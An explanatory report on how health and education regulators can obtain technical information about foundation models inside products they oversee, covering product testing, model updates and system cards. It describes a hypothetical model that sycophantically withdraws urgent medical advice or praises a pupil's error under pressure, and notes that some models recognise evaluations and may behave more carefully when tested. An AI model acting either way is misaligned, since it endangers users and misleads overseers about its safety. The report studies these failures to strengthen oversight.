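# How sector regulators can obtain technical information about foundation models they do not regulate

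## The regulator, the product and the model behind it

A foundation model is an AI model that is trained on broad data and can be used in many different products. The term in EU law is "general-purpose AI model". The best-known examples are the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The company that trains the model and supplies it to others is its developer. A company that builds a product on another company's model, such as a medical software maker or a tutoring service, is a downstream firm.

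Hospitals and schools often use foundation models through products that carry the name of a company other than the model's developer. Sector regulators are public bodies that each have legal authority over one field, such as medical devices, schools or banking, but no general authority over AI developers. When a product goes wrong because of the model inside it, its regulator may never have dealt with the model's developer. To understand the fault, the regulator has to obtain model-level information, meaning facts about the model itself, as well as facts about the finished product.

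### From the developer to the patient or pupil

Several products can use the same foundation model. *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing paper from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), gives the example of a model that could be used both in a tool that identifies tumour tissue in a biopsy image and in a chatbot that discusses the same image and its pathology report.

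*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) places chip makers furthest upstream in the chain behind such a product, followed by cloud companies and data suppliers, then model developers, with application builders and their customers downstream. The last few steps matter most to a health or education regulator. The table shows a typical arrangement, in which the downstream firm rents access to the model.

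| Step | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training data, internal test results and the history of each version; little of the ward or classroom | The model, its built-in safeguards, the terms of use, the retirement date of old versions |
| Cloud platform | Which customers call which model, and how much | Availability, hosting location, some filters and settings |
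| Downstream firm | Its own instructions to the model, the answers that come back, user complaints, whatever the developer chooses to document | The instructions, the checks around the model, the choice of model |
| Hospital or school | The product in use, and its contract with the downstream firm | Who uses the product, for what, and with how much staff supervision |
| Patient or pupil | One conversation | What they type |

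Downstream firms usually rent a model through an application programming interface (API). The firm's software sends text to servers that the developer or a cloud company controls, and those servers run the model and return the answer. The firm never holds the model. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, point out that a developer with many customers depends little on any one of them, while each customer may depend on the developer for the core of its product. Smaller customers generally get a standard contract, and providers reserve the right to change or withdraw the service.

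Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A downstream firm that downloads the weights can keep one version and examine it without worrying about unannounced updates. The firm still does not learn what went into the training data or what the developer found in its own tests.

### Two products with one fault

Two hypothetical products illustrate the problem. One is a symptom-advice device. A patient describes their symptoms, and the software suggests a possible cause and how urgently to seek care. The other is a school tutoring service that explains exercises and corrects pupils' work. Different firms make the two products, but both run on the same foundation model, which the firms rent from its developer.

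In both products, the model gives way to a user who confidently insists on a wrong answer. The device correctly tells a man with a tight chest and an aching arm to call an ambulance. He replies that it is indigestion, that he has had it before and that he knows his own body. After the second or third such message, the device agrees that it is probably indigestion and suggests an antacid. In the tutoring service, a pupil writes that one quarter is larger than one third because four is larger than three. The tutor corrects her, but when she insists, it congratulates her on her reasoning.

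Researchers call this tendency sycophancy. It is a failure mode, which means a repeatable way a model goes wrong, described together with the conditions that trigger it. The conditions matter because the error appears only when a user presses the model without offering new evidence. A tester who asks each question once will see two products that give correct answers.

The cause could lie in several places. The developer may have trained the model on human ratings that favoured agreeable replies, the tutoring firm may have told the model to be encouraging, or the device maker may have removed a safeguard to make conversations flow better. Each cause calls for a different remedy from a different company. Cobbe and colleagues describe how a problem in one supplier's system passes into everything that depends on it, and how a customer who notices odd behaviour may struggle to work out where in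 the chain it began. Here the device maker and the tutoring firm would each see an isolated defect, and anyone who looks at only one of the two products has little reason to suspect a common source.

### Where a regulator's remit stops

A regulator's remit is the people, products and activities over which the law gives it authority. For the FDA, the boundary is the legal definition of a medical device, which depends largely on intended use. Software intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease can be a device, but software for hospital administration, or for encouraging a healthy lifestyle without reference to disease, generally is not.

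The FDA therefore regulates medical devices that contain generative AI, but not generative AI as such. According to its 2024 briefing paper, the agency oversees generative products "that meet the definition of a device", and developers do not generally intend foundation models for use as devices. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) likewise states that the agency has authority only over software functions that meet the definition. The symptom-advice device would meet that definition because it gives a patient specific advice about a possible illness, but the model underneath it would not.

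A device regulator has a sensible reason to stop there. It asks whether a product is safe and effective for a stated purpose, and a foundation model has no single purpose to judge it by. A model's tendency to agree with the user, for example, may do no harm in a tool for drafting party invitations. But the boundary is not always clear, because the model's behaviour can move a product across it. The FDA gives the example of software that summarises a patient's conversation with a clinician, which does something quite different from summarising if the model invents a diagnosis that nobody mentioned.

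Responsibility stays with the device maker. The FDA's older guidance on off-the-shelf software says that a manufacturer using it gives up control of the software's life cycle but "still bears the responsibility" for the device's performance. The 2024 paper acknowledges that manufacturers may find it hard to learn about a foundation model's architecture, training method or data. This weakens an argument that healthcare providers have been pressing on the agency. According to *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026), provider groups want technology companies to answer for these devices because the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. A device maker is surely better equipped than a doctor, but it may know rather little compared with the developer of the model inside its device.

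The FDA has not settled what to do about this. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper suggesting, among other things, that developers could voluntarily submit confidential files on foundation models. The agency's page for the paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, states that it is not guidance and leaves open whether the ideas fit within existing legal powers. Comments closed on 19 October. Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, counted hundreds of them, with the policy still to come.

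Health regulators at least have a product to examine. The FDA reviews many medical devices before sale. The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) oversees medicines and medical devices, but private certification firms, known as approved bodies, assess most higher-risk devices before sale.

Education mostly lacks pre-market review. In England, the schools inspectorate, Ofsted, can ask a head teacher how pupils use a tutoring service, but it does not approve the service and has no power over the firm that sells it or the developer of the model. No US federal agency clears teaching software before schools buy it. So the same fault could come up in a pre-market review of the symptom-advice device but go unexamined in the tutoring service, unless a school or its local authority checked for it.

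The EU's AI Act, by contrast, has one set of rules for general-purpose AI models and another for AI systems, the finished products that people use. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the developers of the models, which makes it an AI authority, a body with powers over developers as such. National market surveillance authorities check whether products on the market, including AI systems, comply with EU law. The strictest product duties apply to high-risk AI systems, a category that includes many medical and educational uses. A tutoring service that marks pupils' work and uses the results to steer their learning would probably be high-risk, while one that only answers questions might not be.

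This is a change for education because it creates a body with power over some classroom software. That body need not be the one that inspects schools, and neither supervises the model. The split partly answers an objection that Cobbe and colleagues raised to an earlier draft of the Act. They warned that a company using an AI service for a new purpose could become responsible for training and testing requirements it could not meet, while the company that built the technology faced no obligations. The final Act puts duties directly on model developers, but it also divides knowledge about any one product between two sets of authorities.

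In the UK, the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority supervise banks, insurers and markets, and the law already lets them oversee certain technology suppliers directly.

### What the FDA has cleared so far

The symptom-advice device has no authorised counterpart in the United States. After the August paper appeared, a spokesperson for the FDA's parent department told MedTech Dive that the agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, none of them generative. The Congressional Research Service had reached the same conclusion in June. Earlier, *How AI is used in FDA-authorized medical devices* (Ruiz and Lotter, 2025) reviewed 1,016 authorisations and found none that involved a large language model.

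*Foundation Models in AI SaMD* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps device makers through FDA review, lists 14 cleared devices that it identifies with foundation models. Only two of those identifications rest on explicit wording in the FDA's public records. The summaries for K252970, cleared on 7 January 2026, and K253578, cleared on 26 February, both describe a "foundation model-based" AI system. Both devices, made by Aidoc, analyse CT scans and flag those that show certain urgent findings. They do not converse with users or write advice. Aidoc also announced the underlying model as its own, so the FDA can put questions about the model to the same company whose device it is reviewing.

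The evidence for the other 12 entries is weaker. Four have FDA summaries that mention techniques common in foundation models but do not use the term. For the remaining eight, Innolitics inferred the use of a foundation model from press releases, research papers or the breadth of what the product does. One of these, Paige Prostate, runs on a design that, according to the company, predates its foundation model. The entry on the list closest to a language-model device is Annalise Enterprise. Its parent company has launched a language model for radiology, but the FDA summary does not connect the two.

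The conflict therefore comes mostly from terminology. A foundation model need not generate text, and a device can contain one without being generative in the FDA's sense. The limits of that sense are also unclear. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the August paper's definition, which covers synthetic images as well as text, and Ruiz and Lotter found over 100 devices that use AI to generate data of some kind. It is safer to claim only that no authorised device is publicly documented as running on a large language model.

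The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices does not reliably show which ones contain foundation models. The FDA compiles it mainly by looking for AI-related terms in the devices' public summaries and warns that it is not comprehensive. The agency has said it will explore ways to tag devices that incorporate foundation models, but as of May 2026, Innolitics still described the tagging as planned. Innolitics also argues that manufacturers prefer familiar phrases such as "deep learning" because they make clearance easier and reveal less to competitors. Innolitics has a service to sell, but it also works in this field. If it is right, the public record understates how many devices contain foundation models, though FDA reviewers may have seen more in the confidential submissions.

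Patients are using generative AI even without an authorised device. MedTech Dive describes an FDA pilot that exempts participating companies from premarket authorisation while they collect real-world data. One participant provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent. People also ask general-purpose chatbots about their symptoms, and these chatbots are outside the FDA's remit.

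### The accountability horizon

Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which an actor in the chain cannot "see". A company generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those partners deal with, but may know nothing of the connections further along. The school knows the tutoring firm and may know which model the firm uses, but it is unlikely to know which version answered a pupil on a given day.

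Even when the parties are known, assessing a risk properly takes knowledge of both the model and the setting in which it is used. The developer controls how the model is built but cannot foresee every setting in which customers will use it. The downstream firm knows its own setting but typically lacks access to the model, and often has little information about its training and testing. Cobbe and colleagues conclude that in many cases no single actor knows or controls enough of both sides to assess the risk reliably. Updates add to the difficulty, because an assessment of one version of a model may not hold for the next.

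Their argument is conceptual and illustrated with examples, and it does not measure how often the horizon is an obstacle. It seems right for the two invented products. The developer could know that its model yields under pressure but not that a patient with chest pain is relying on it, while the device maker knows about the patient but may not know about the weakness. A regulator that gets its information only from the device maker may therefore not learn about the weakness either.

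Cen and colleagues have since tried to map these links from public documents. They started with 36 foundation model providers, ran searches for each month from November 2022, and used a language model to extract relationships between organisations from the news articles, press releases and company blogs they found. By October 2026 the collection held over 13,000 documents and about 9,700 organisations. More than half of those organisations drop out when the researchers remove names that appear in fewer than three rows of the data, so much of the network is based on only one or two mentions of an organisation.

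The map is most complete around the large providers, where the search began. It has less detail on application builders and their customers, where a health or education regulator would want to start. Public documents also omit much about private deals. A press release may announce that a tutoring company has partnered with a model developer, but which version the company uses, and what the developer has told it about that version's faults, would normally be in contracts and correspondence that a web search can't find.

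## What testing can show and what only the developer knows

Eight questions cover most of the information a regulator would need to understand a fault like the one in the symptom-advice device and the tutoring service.

1. Which exact version of the model does the product use? A brand name is too loose, since a developer may offer several versions under one name.
2. What failures in this field does the developer already know about? "May make mistakes" is no help. "Withdraws urgent advice after two or three objections" is.
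3. How well does the model perform for the people concerned, such as children, older patients or people writing in a second language?
4. How do the built-in safeguards behave, and who can loosen them or switch them off?
5. What changes, how often, and how much notice does the downstream firm get?
6. What has already gone wrong with this model in other products?
7. What did the developer train the model on, and what did it test it on?
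8. What logs of the model's inputs and outputs exist, who holds them and for how long?

The FDA's August 2026 paper suggested confidential files on foundation models and sketched a similar list of contents for them. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), a note from a health law firm, such a file could cover failure modes, results for subgroups, safeguards, training data, commitments about updates and the availability of logs. Those are six of the eight items, and Hall Render does not mention the other two, the exact version and past incidents.

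### The case for testing only the product

There is a respectable argument that a regulator needs none of this, because it can test the finished product. The argument depends on five premises:

1. Patients and pupils deal only with the finished product, so only its behaviour can hurt them.
2. A tester can run enough realistic conversations to find the failures that matter.
3. The product that people use next month will be the product that the tester examined.
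4. The product behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use.
5. When a test exposes a failure, the regulator can have it fixed by going to the product's maker, wherever the failure began.

The claim that the product's behaviour is what matters is hard to dispute. The law firm WSGR points out that a device's performance may depend on its instructions to the model, the documents it looks up, its guardrails, its place in the clinic's workflow and its user interface. A good score for the model alone is therefore unlikely to show that the device is competent. The device may also perform well despite a bad score, because its maker can compensate for the model's mistakes. For example, the maker of the symptom-advice device could add a fixed rule that anyone reporting chest pain with an aching arm is told to call an ambulance, whatever the model writes.

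At least one real device, UpDoc, seems to work along these lines. The FDA cleared it in December 2025, and Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes it as a conversational interface to a fixed protocol. Innolitics regards its language-model function as narrow and supervised by clinicians. That is hard to reconcile with the statement by the FDA's parent department that no authorised device is generative.

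Industry also favours judging the product. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce urged the FDA to test specific tasks under defined conditions of use and to avoid broad claims about a system's "competency". The Chamber's members include foundation model providers, who would have less to disclose under this approach, but its point about tasks is fair.

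### The FDA's proposal to benchmark the finished device

The August paper describes the most developed approach to product testing so far. As Eglovitch quotes it, the FDA would evaluate "the final user-facing device", configured as it would be in real use, and "not the foundation model standing alone". Testing before sale would have two stages: device benchmarking and clinical confirmation.

Benchmarking means running the device through many standard tests without patients. The FDA suggests ten elements and would choose among them according to the device's purpose and risk. The middle column below follows Innolitics' account of these elements. The last column applies the same ideas to the tutoring service, which is outside the FDA's authority.

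| Element | What to probe in a medical device | Equivalent in the tutoring service |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising danger and escalating | Time taken to send a worsening patient to care; false reassurance; needless alarms | Whether the tutor alerts an adult when a pupil mentions self-harm |
| Staying within scope | Tricks, emotional pressure and gradual drift; refusing too much also counts as failure | Requests for a finished essay or unsuitable chat |
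| Calibration and deferral | False confidence about contested or outdated information | Admitting that a question is ambiguous |
| Clinical knowledge | Guidelines, drug interactions, special populations | Correct subject matter for the syllabus |
| Gathering information | Follow-up questions; settling on a cause too early | Finding out why the pupil thinks a quarter is larger than a third |
| Numbers and measurements | Doses, unit conversions, implausible values | Arithmetic and marking |
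| Communication | Plain language, empathy, users' tendency to trust the machine | Reading age; pupils who stop thinking for themselves |
| Robustness | Repeated runs, rewordings, long conversations | Whether a correction survives the third objection |
| Subgroup performance | Demographics, dialects, accents, literacy | Age, second-language pupils, special educational needs |
| Agentic competence | Planning, noticing tool errors, human checks before irreversible steps | Relevant only if the tutor acts, for example by sending marks to the school |

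A competent tester working through this list would have a good chance of catching the fault in the symptom-advice device, because the list includes false reassurance, emotional pressure and long conversations. The device maker would set its methods and pass marks in advance. Any person or other language model judging the answers would have to be independent of both the device maker and the model's developer.

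Clinical confirmation would then test the device in conditions closer to real care. The maker could run it on recorded inputs from real patients, or run it alongside live care while hiding its outputs from everyone involved, which the FDA calls shadow deployment. It could also use actors as standardised patients, or ask clinicians to judge the device's answers in real cases. The most demanding option is a prospective study, which enrols patients and follows them over time. The FDA would ask for more evidence on riskier devices, but it does not expect a prospective study for every device.

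These methods differ in whether they can detect this fault. The man with chest pain gets bad advice only after he reads the good advice and argues with it. Tests on old records miss this because the records contain no reply to the model's new answer, and shadow deployment misses it because the patient never sees the answer. Actors can expose the fault, but only if someone thinks to brief them to argue.

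The FDA modelled its proposal on how medicine trains and licenses doctors, who are not tested on every case they might see. The comparison is useful but limited, because one doctor's bad habit affects only that doctor's patients, while a flaw in a model can appear simultaneously in every product that uses it.

Lenz (2026) makes a more practical criticism in *Regulating a Moving Target*. She thinks benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially what device makers already call verification and validation, and that the FDA has skipped an earlier question. Pass marks should follow from a specification of what the device has to do, but the FDA does not discuss how to write one for a device whose answers vary. The tutoring service has the same difficulty. A tester can't mark a conversation right or wrong until someone decides whether the tutor should hold its ground after the third objection,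 try another explanation or fetch a teacher.

Comments on the paper offered widely varied advice, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. Firm policy could take years. The FDA released its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and key guidance followed years later, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

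The FDA has offered the best form of product testing, but it does not claim that such testing lets a regulator ignore the model. If it did, it would have no use for confidential model files.

### How many clean tests are enough?

Suppose a tester runs n conversations and sees no failures. If the conversations are independent and the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n when p is small. Drug safety specialists use the same "rule of 3" when a trial finds no cases of a suspected side effect, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains.

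After 3,000 conversations without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. A product that handles a million conversations a year could therefore fail in 1,000 of them. It might also never fail, because 3/n is only the highest rate the test has not ruled out. To lower that upper limit to ten failures in a million, the tester would need 300,000 conversations without a failure.

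If a device fails once in 10,000 conversations, a test of 3,000 has a 74% chance of finding no failures, but a million conversations would produce about 100. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) reports that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day.

Even these figures are optimistic, because the rule holds only if the tests resemble real use, the tests are independent and the tester notices every failure. Suppose the tester wrote 30 scenarios and reworded each one 100 times. If the rewording makes little difference to the answers, the tester has closer to 30 tests than 3,000, and the ceiling rises to 1 in 10. The rule also applies to subgroups, so if only 150 of the 3,000 conversations involve children, the ceiling for children is 1 in 50.

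Missed failures also matter. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers who see "no serious adverse effects were seen" to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. If a grader spots only half of the device's bad answers, the upper limit on its rate of bad answers doubles to 2 in 1,000.

Defenders of product testing can fairly reply that testers don't have to choose conversations at random. If one conversation in 1,000 involves a patient who has symptoms of a heart attack and argues about them, a random sample of 3,000 will contain about three. A tester who knows about the problem can write 3,000 such conversations. If the device passes them all, the ceiling on the rate of this failure falls to 1 in 1,000 of those conversations, or 1 in 1,000,000 of all conversations.

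A tester can focus on patients who argue only after thinking of that case, and the developer may have seen the pattern years earlier in a different product. This is the strongest practical reason to ask developers about known failures, since a regulator with a limited budget can use the answers to decide which tests to spend it on.

Better statistics can also help. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* starts from each query's probability of producing the unwanted behaviour, which a tester can estimate by asking the same question many times. The highest of these probabilities tend to grow in a regular way as the set of queries gets larger. The researchers use the growth between the worst 1% and the worst 0.1% of a 1,000-query test to forecast the worst query's probability in a deployment of 100,000. They acknowledge that the forecasts can be sensitive to the choice of test queries.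 If the 1,000 queries include no patients who argue, the forecast seems unlikely to account for them.

The FDA accepts that exhaustive testing is impractical. Eglovitch quotes the agency as saying that "the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large" for the traditional approach. The FDA therefore asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. That monitoring could include repeating the benchmarks, having independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watching for declining performance.

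The Innolitics author has argued for this trade since 2024 because, he says, monitoring catches failures that nobody could have predicted. He is probably right about that, although his clients would also save money before launch. Lenz doubts that the FDA will go through with it. The agency has offered similar trades in earlier guidance but, in her experience, has been reluctant to make them. Monitoring also finds failures only after they have affected patients, and a man who took an antacid for a heart attack may die before he can report it.

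### When the model changes after the test

A test describes one version of a product. The FDA's 2024 briefing paper warned that generative products may rely on models "that are meant to change rapidly and often". Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) distinguishes changes started by the device maker from those caused by the model's own evolution or an update by its developer. The device maker does not control the second kind.

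In a set of questions for the FDA published in October 2024, Innolitics proposed a way for a device maker to detect when a cloud provider changes a model without saying so. The device maker would repeat a fixed performance test every night, and a sudden change in the results would suggest that the model had changed.

A nightly test would catch some changes in the model and miss others. Suppose the maker tests 200 conversations a night and 1% normally fail. The maker would expect two failures a night and might investigate if there were six or more. If the model hadn't changed, that would still happen by chance about one night in 60. If an update tripled the failure rate, it would happen on slightly more than half of all nights, so the maker would probably know within a few days.

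An update might also make a rarer failure ten times more common, raising its rate from 1 in 10,000 conversations to 1 in 1,000. Even after the update, testing would find no failures on about four nights in five. Over a million conversations, the update would add 900 failures.

A downstream firm can reduce the risk by choosing a fixed version of the model, if the developer offers one, and by negotiating for notice of changes. But a fixed version lasts only until the developer retires it, and the filters and software around the model may change before then. The firm also cannot always undo the effects of a change. The tutoring firm, for example, could rewrite its instructions after an update and still fail to restore the tutor's earlier behaviour. In *AI Supply Chains*, Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025) use the term "dispersed control" for cases where an upstream change alters a product's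 behaviour and no adjustment by the product's own maker can restore it.

The product can get worse even when nobody changes it. Lenz notes that performance may drift without any discrete modification, but the FDA's quality rules require a device maker to verify a released device again only when its design changes. For example, a firm may test a tutoring service on 15-year-olds and later sign a contract to provide it to nine-year-olds.

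### Leaked questions and recognised tests

Foundation models are trained on enormous collections of text, which can include published tests and their answers. A model trained on the questions may score well without being able to handle new cases. According to Innolitics, the FDA names this problem, data contamination, as one of three difficulties with public benchmarks. The others are saturation, when most models score so highly that the test no longer distinguishes between them, and test cases that do not represent real use.

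A regulator can look for contamination by writing new questions of similar difficulty and comparing the scores. If a model gets 95% on the published questions and 80% on the new ones, it may have memorised some of the answers, or the new questions may be harder. The developer can check more directly by searching the training data for the test questions. But according to the FDA's 2024 briefing paper, the datasets are often so large that developers cannot know everything in them.

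The obvious defence is to keep the questions secret. WSGR reports that the FDA is asking whether qualified third parties could hold "sequestered" datasets, which device makers would never see. But when a device maker rents its model, each test question goes to the model's developer or a cloud company, so the test is slightly less secret after its first use. Whoever holds the questions would need a supply of new questions and a contract that stops those companies from keeping the questions or training on them.

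There is also a tension with another idea in the paper that Innolitics welcomes, a common exam for all devices. Shared tests would let FDA reviewers compare scores across applications, but they would also give every firm the same questions to prepare for.

Some models can also recognize that they are being tested, often from the wording of the prompt. A prompt that lists every relevant symptom in order, with perfect spelling, does not read like a message from a frightened patient. Developers have found comments in models' written reasoning that a prompt looks like an evaluation. If a model is more careful when it recognizes a test, the test will make it look safer than it is.

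A tester can make the cues less obvious by using real messages, including their spelling mistakes, and by running tests through the ordinary product at ordinary times. Shadow deployment also makes the cues less obvious because its inputs come from live care, but the patient cannot argue back. To address both problems, a tester would need people who behave and push back like real users, which is slow and expensive.

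Outsiders cannot easily tell whether any of this has worked. Developers often hide a model's full reasoning from customers, so a downstream firm or a regulator may see only the final answer. The developer can read the reasoning, examine the model's internal activity and compare its behaviour in tests with its behaviour in use.

### One fault in many products

Testing one product at a time also makes a shared fault look smaller than it is. Suppose ten products use the same model, each fails in the same way once in 1,000 conversations, and a different tester runs 300 conversations on each. Each tester has about a 26% chance of seeing the failure. Two or three of them will probably see it, most likely once, and may well dismiss it as chance. If the testers pooled their 3,000 conversations, they would have about three failures of the same kind, which would be much harder to dismiss.

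To pool the results, the testers have to know that the products share a model, and preferably a version. Which model and version a product uses is therefore one of the most valuable of the eight questions. The answers would let the device regulator and whoever oversees the tutoring service discover that they are looking at the same model.

Finding the cause of a fault is even harder. Hopkins and colleagues compare AI components to ingredients in a blended soup, whereas parts in a modular supply chain are more like Lego bricks. Different combinations of model, data and adjustments can produce the same behaviour, so it may not be possible to identify the faulty component from behaviour alone.

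A regulator could ask the product's maker to explain the product's outputs. Hopkins and colleagues tested how well such explanations work when several firms contribute to a system and none can examine the others' models. They used a common type of explanation that estimates how small changes in each input would affect the output. In one version, a single party with access to all the models calculated the explanation. In the other, each firm explained its own model and passed the result along, and the last firm combined the results.

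The mathematical result applies to a straight chain of d firms. The expected squared error in the final explanation is at most C^(d−1) times the error at the start of the chain, plus a further term that grows with the number of steps. C is a constant that depends on the models and on how accurately each firm explains its own part. If C were 2, a chain of four firms could multiply the initial error by eight.

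The researchers then simulated chains of different lengths and widths, running 50 trials with 100 inputs in each. The combined explanations generally differed more from the whole-system explanations as the chains grew longer and as more suppliers fed into each step. Someone seeking a different decision, such as a rejected job applicant, would have had to change more than necessary if they followed a combined explanation.

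This evidence is indirect and only suggestive. The models were small neural networks with artificial data, and the explanations were sets of numbers, unlike a developer's written account of a language model's faults. The chain behind the symptom-advice device is also short. But the error arose because the last firm could not examine the models before its own and had to rely on what their makers passed on. The tutoring firm is in the same position when a regulator asks why its tutor gave way.

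### What a regulator can find out for itself

A sector regulator can start testing without special powers by subscribing to the tutoring service, or by paying for access to the underlying model as any customer would. Some developers' terms restrict attempts to get round safeguards, so a regulator that plans to attempt this should ask the developer first.

The regulator can learn most about the cause of the sycophancy fault by running the same conversations through the finished product and through the model alone, without the downstream firm's instructions. If both give in to the user equally often, the cause probably lies with the developer. If only the product does, the firm's instructions or adjustments are the more likely cause. This comparison is reliable only if the regulator knows which version of the model the product uses.

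Computing costs are modest. If each conversation has six exchanges, 3,000 conversations need 18,000 replies, which would cost $360 at an assumed two cents per reply. Judging the replies costs more, because a clinician or teacher who spends three minutes on each conversation would need 150 hours.

*Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare* (2025) describes the choice among benchmarks, human evaluation and evaluation by another model as a trade-off between rigour, practicality and scale. Innolitics suggests combining human and model evaluation. For 10,000 reports, people could mark 1,000 and use them to train a language model to judge the rest. A regulator that does this should keep checking samples by hand, because if the judging model also tends to agree with confident patients, it will pass the answers that the test is meant to catch.

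Regulators would need a public testing institute to run tests that ordinary customers cannot. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, tests models in cooperation with developers, and the EU's AI Office has legal power to evaluate models. With the right access, an institute can test a model before release, switch off its safeguards to see what they block, and read reasoning that is hidden from customers. It can also keep secret test sets and use them for several regulators at once. Its staff may not know what a dangerous answer looks like in a school or clinic, so the sector regulator would still have to supply the scenarios and the marking rules.

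| Question | Regulator with paid access | Testing institute with special access | What the developer may still hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact version | The version name, where the service shows it | The version under test | Unannounced changes behind the same name |
| Known failures | Those the tester thinks to look for | More, including those that safeguards hide | Findings from internal tests and customers' complaints |
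| Results for groups | Measurable, with realistic test users | Measurable in larger samples | Earlier results, if anyone broke them down by group |
| Safeguards | How they respond from outside | How the model behaves without them | Which customers can loosen them |
| Changes | Large ones, after they happen | Differences between old and new versions | Plans, reasons and notice periods |
| Past incidents | Public reports | Public reports and its own findings | Reports from all its customers |
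| Training and test data | Signs of leaked questions | Stronger signs | The data and the full test results |
| Logs | Its own conversations | Its own tests | What it records and how long it keeps it |

Testing is better for learning how a model behaves than for learning about its history or the developer's plans. A regulator that tests the tutoring service, however thoroughly, will not find out that another customer complained about the same fault last spring, or that the developer intends to replace the model next month.

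Sometimes the developer will not know the answer either. It may never have tested the model with children, or it may have deleted the logs that would show how often patients persuaded the symptom-advice device not to call an ambulance. A regulator should still ask, because if the developer has no results for children, the regulator knows that it will have to run those tests itself or require the tutoring firm to do so.

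## Model cards and other published documents

A regulator needs neither legal power nor the developer's consent to read published documents. Several developers publish a long technical document with each major model, including some information that only they could provide. But they write these documents mainly for customers, researchers and governments worried about severe risks, so a health or education regulator often has to rely on information meant for others.

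### Four kinds of document

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell et al., 2019) proposed that anyone who releases a trained model should attach a model card, a page or two on the model's intended uses, data, test results and limits. The paper recommended separate results for different groups of people, because a good average can hide poor performance for some of them. Its two examples were narrow models, one that detected smiles in photographs and one that scored comments for toxicity.

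A foundation model has no such short list of uses, so its documents have grown longer. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a project that turns these documents into trading cards for comparison, lists the one for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about 28,000 words, or roughly two hours' reading. Such documents are usually called system cards because they also cover the safeguards and products around the model, but developers don't use the terms "model card" and "system card" consistently.

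Model cards are easy to confuse with two other documents. A safety framework is a developer's standing policy for handling severe risks from any of its models. A product label, which includes the instructions for use, describes a finished product, such as the symptom-advice device.

| Document | Who writes it | Main readers | What obliges the writer to be accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | The model's developer | Researchers, customers | Mostly general law against deceptive trading |
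| System card | The model's developer | Customers, researchers, the press | The same, plus a Californian ban on false statements about catastrophic risk |
| Safety framework | The model's developer | Governments, the public, its own staff | A Californian ban on false statements about following it |
| Medical device label | The device maker | Patients, clinicians | Device law; in the US, false or misleading labelling makes the device illegal to sell |

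The tutoring service has no equivalent of the medical device label, so a school has only the firm's marketing and whatever the contract promises.

Honest developers also make mistakes in these documents. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and a day later removed a quotation it had attributed to the wrong model. In June it corrected figures labelled with the wrong model's name in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. A correction by OpenAI would matter more to a health regulator. Nineteen days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI revised the model's health scores because it had set up the tests wrongly. Both companies list such corrections openly, but anyone who saved the first version of the Astra card has the wrong health scores.

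### One system card and eight questions

Suppose the symptom-advice device and the tutoring service both run on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026. The table shows how fully the model's system card answers the eight questions for each product.

| Question | Symptom-advice device | Tutoring service |
|---|---|---|
| Exact version | Half answered: the model's name, but not the version the device uses | The same |
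| Known failures in this field | Half answered: average health scores | Blank on teaching |
| Results for groups | Blank: no breakdown of the health scores by age or language | Half answered: safety tests for under-18s |
| Safeguards | Half answered: they differ between technical interfaces | The same, plus protections for teenagers |
| Changes and notice | Half answered: a log of past edits to the card | The same |
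| Past incidents | Blank on health | Blank on schools |
| Training and test data | Half answered: a public health test, but one vague sentence on training data | Almost blank |
| Logs | Almost blank | Almost blank |

Health has its own chapter. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra on HealthBench, a public test of answers to health questions, and on HealthBench Professional, which covers clinicians' uses. Graders mark each answer against a list of points, so a long answer can gain marks by mentioning more things. OpenAI therefore adjusts the scores for length. On HealthBench Professional, it deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000. The model's answers averaged 3,185 characters, so the adjustment lowered its score by about 3.5 points, from 68.2 to 64.7. The previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 60.5.

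According to the appendix on GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model, its HealthBench answers were about 45% shorter than its predecessor's, and its adjusted score fell from 57.0 to 53.2. OpenAI attributes the drop to answers that covered fewer of the details on the graders' lists. If the device maker's product asks the model for brief replies to fit a phone screen, those replies might leave out details in the same way.

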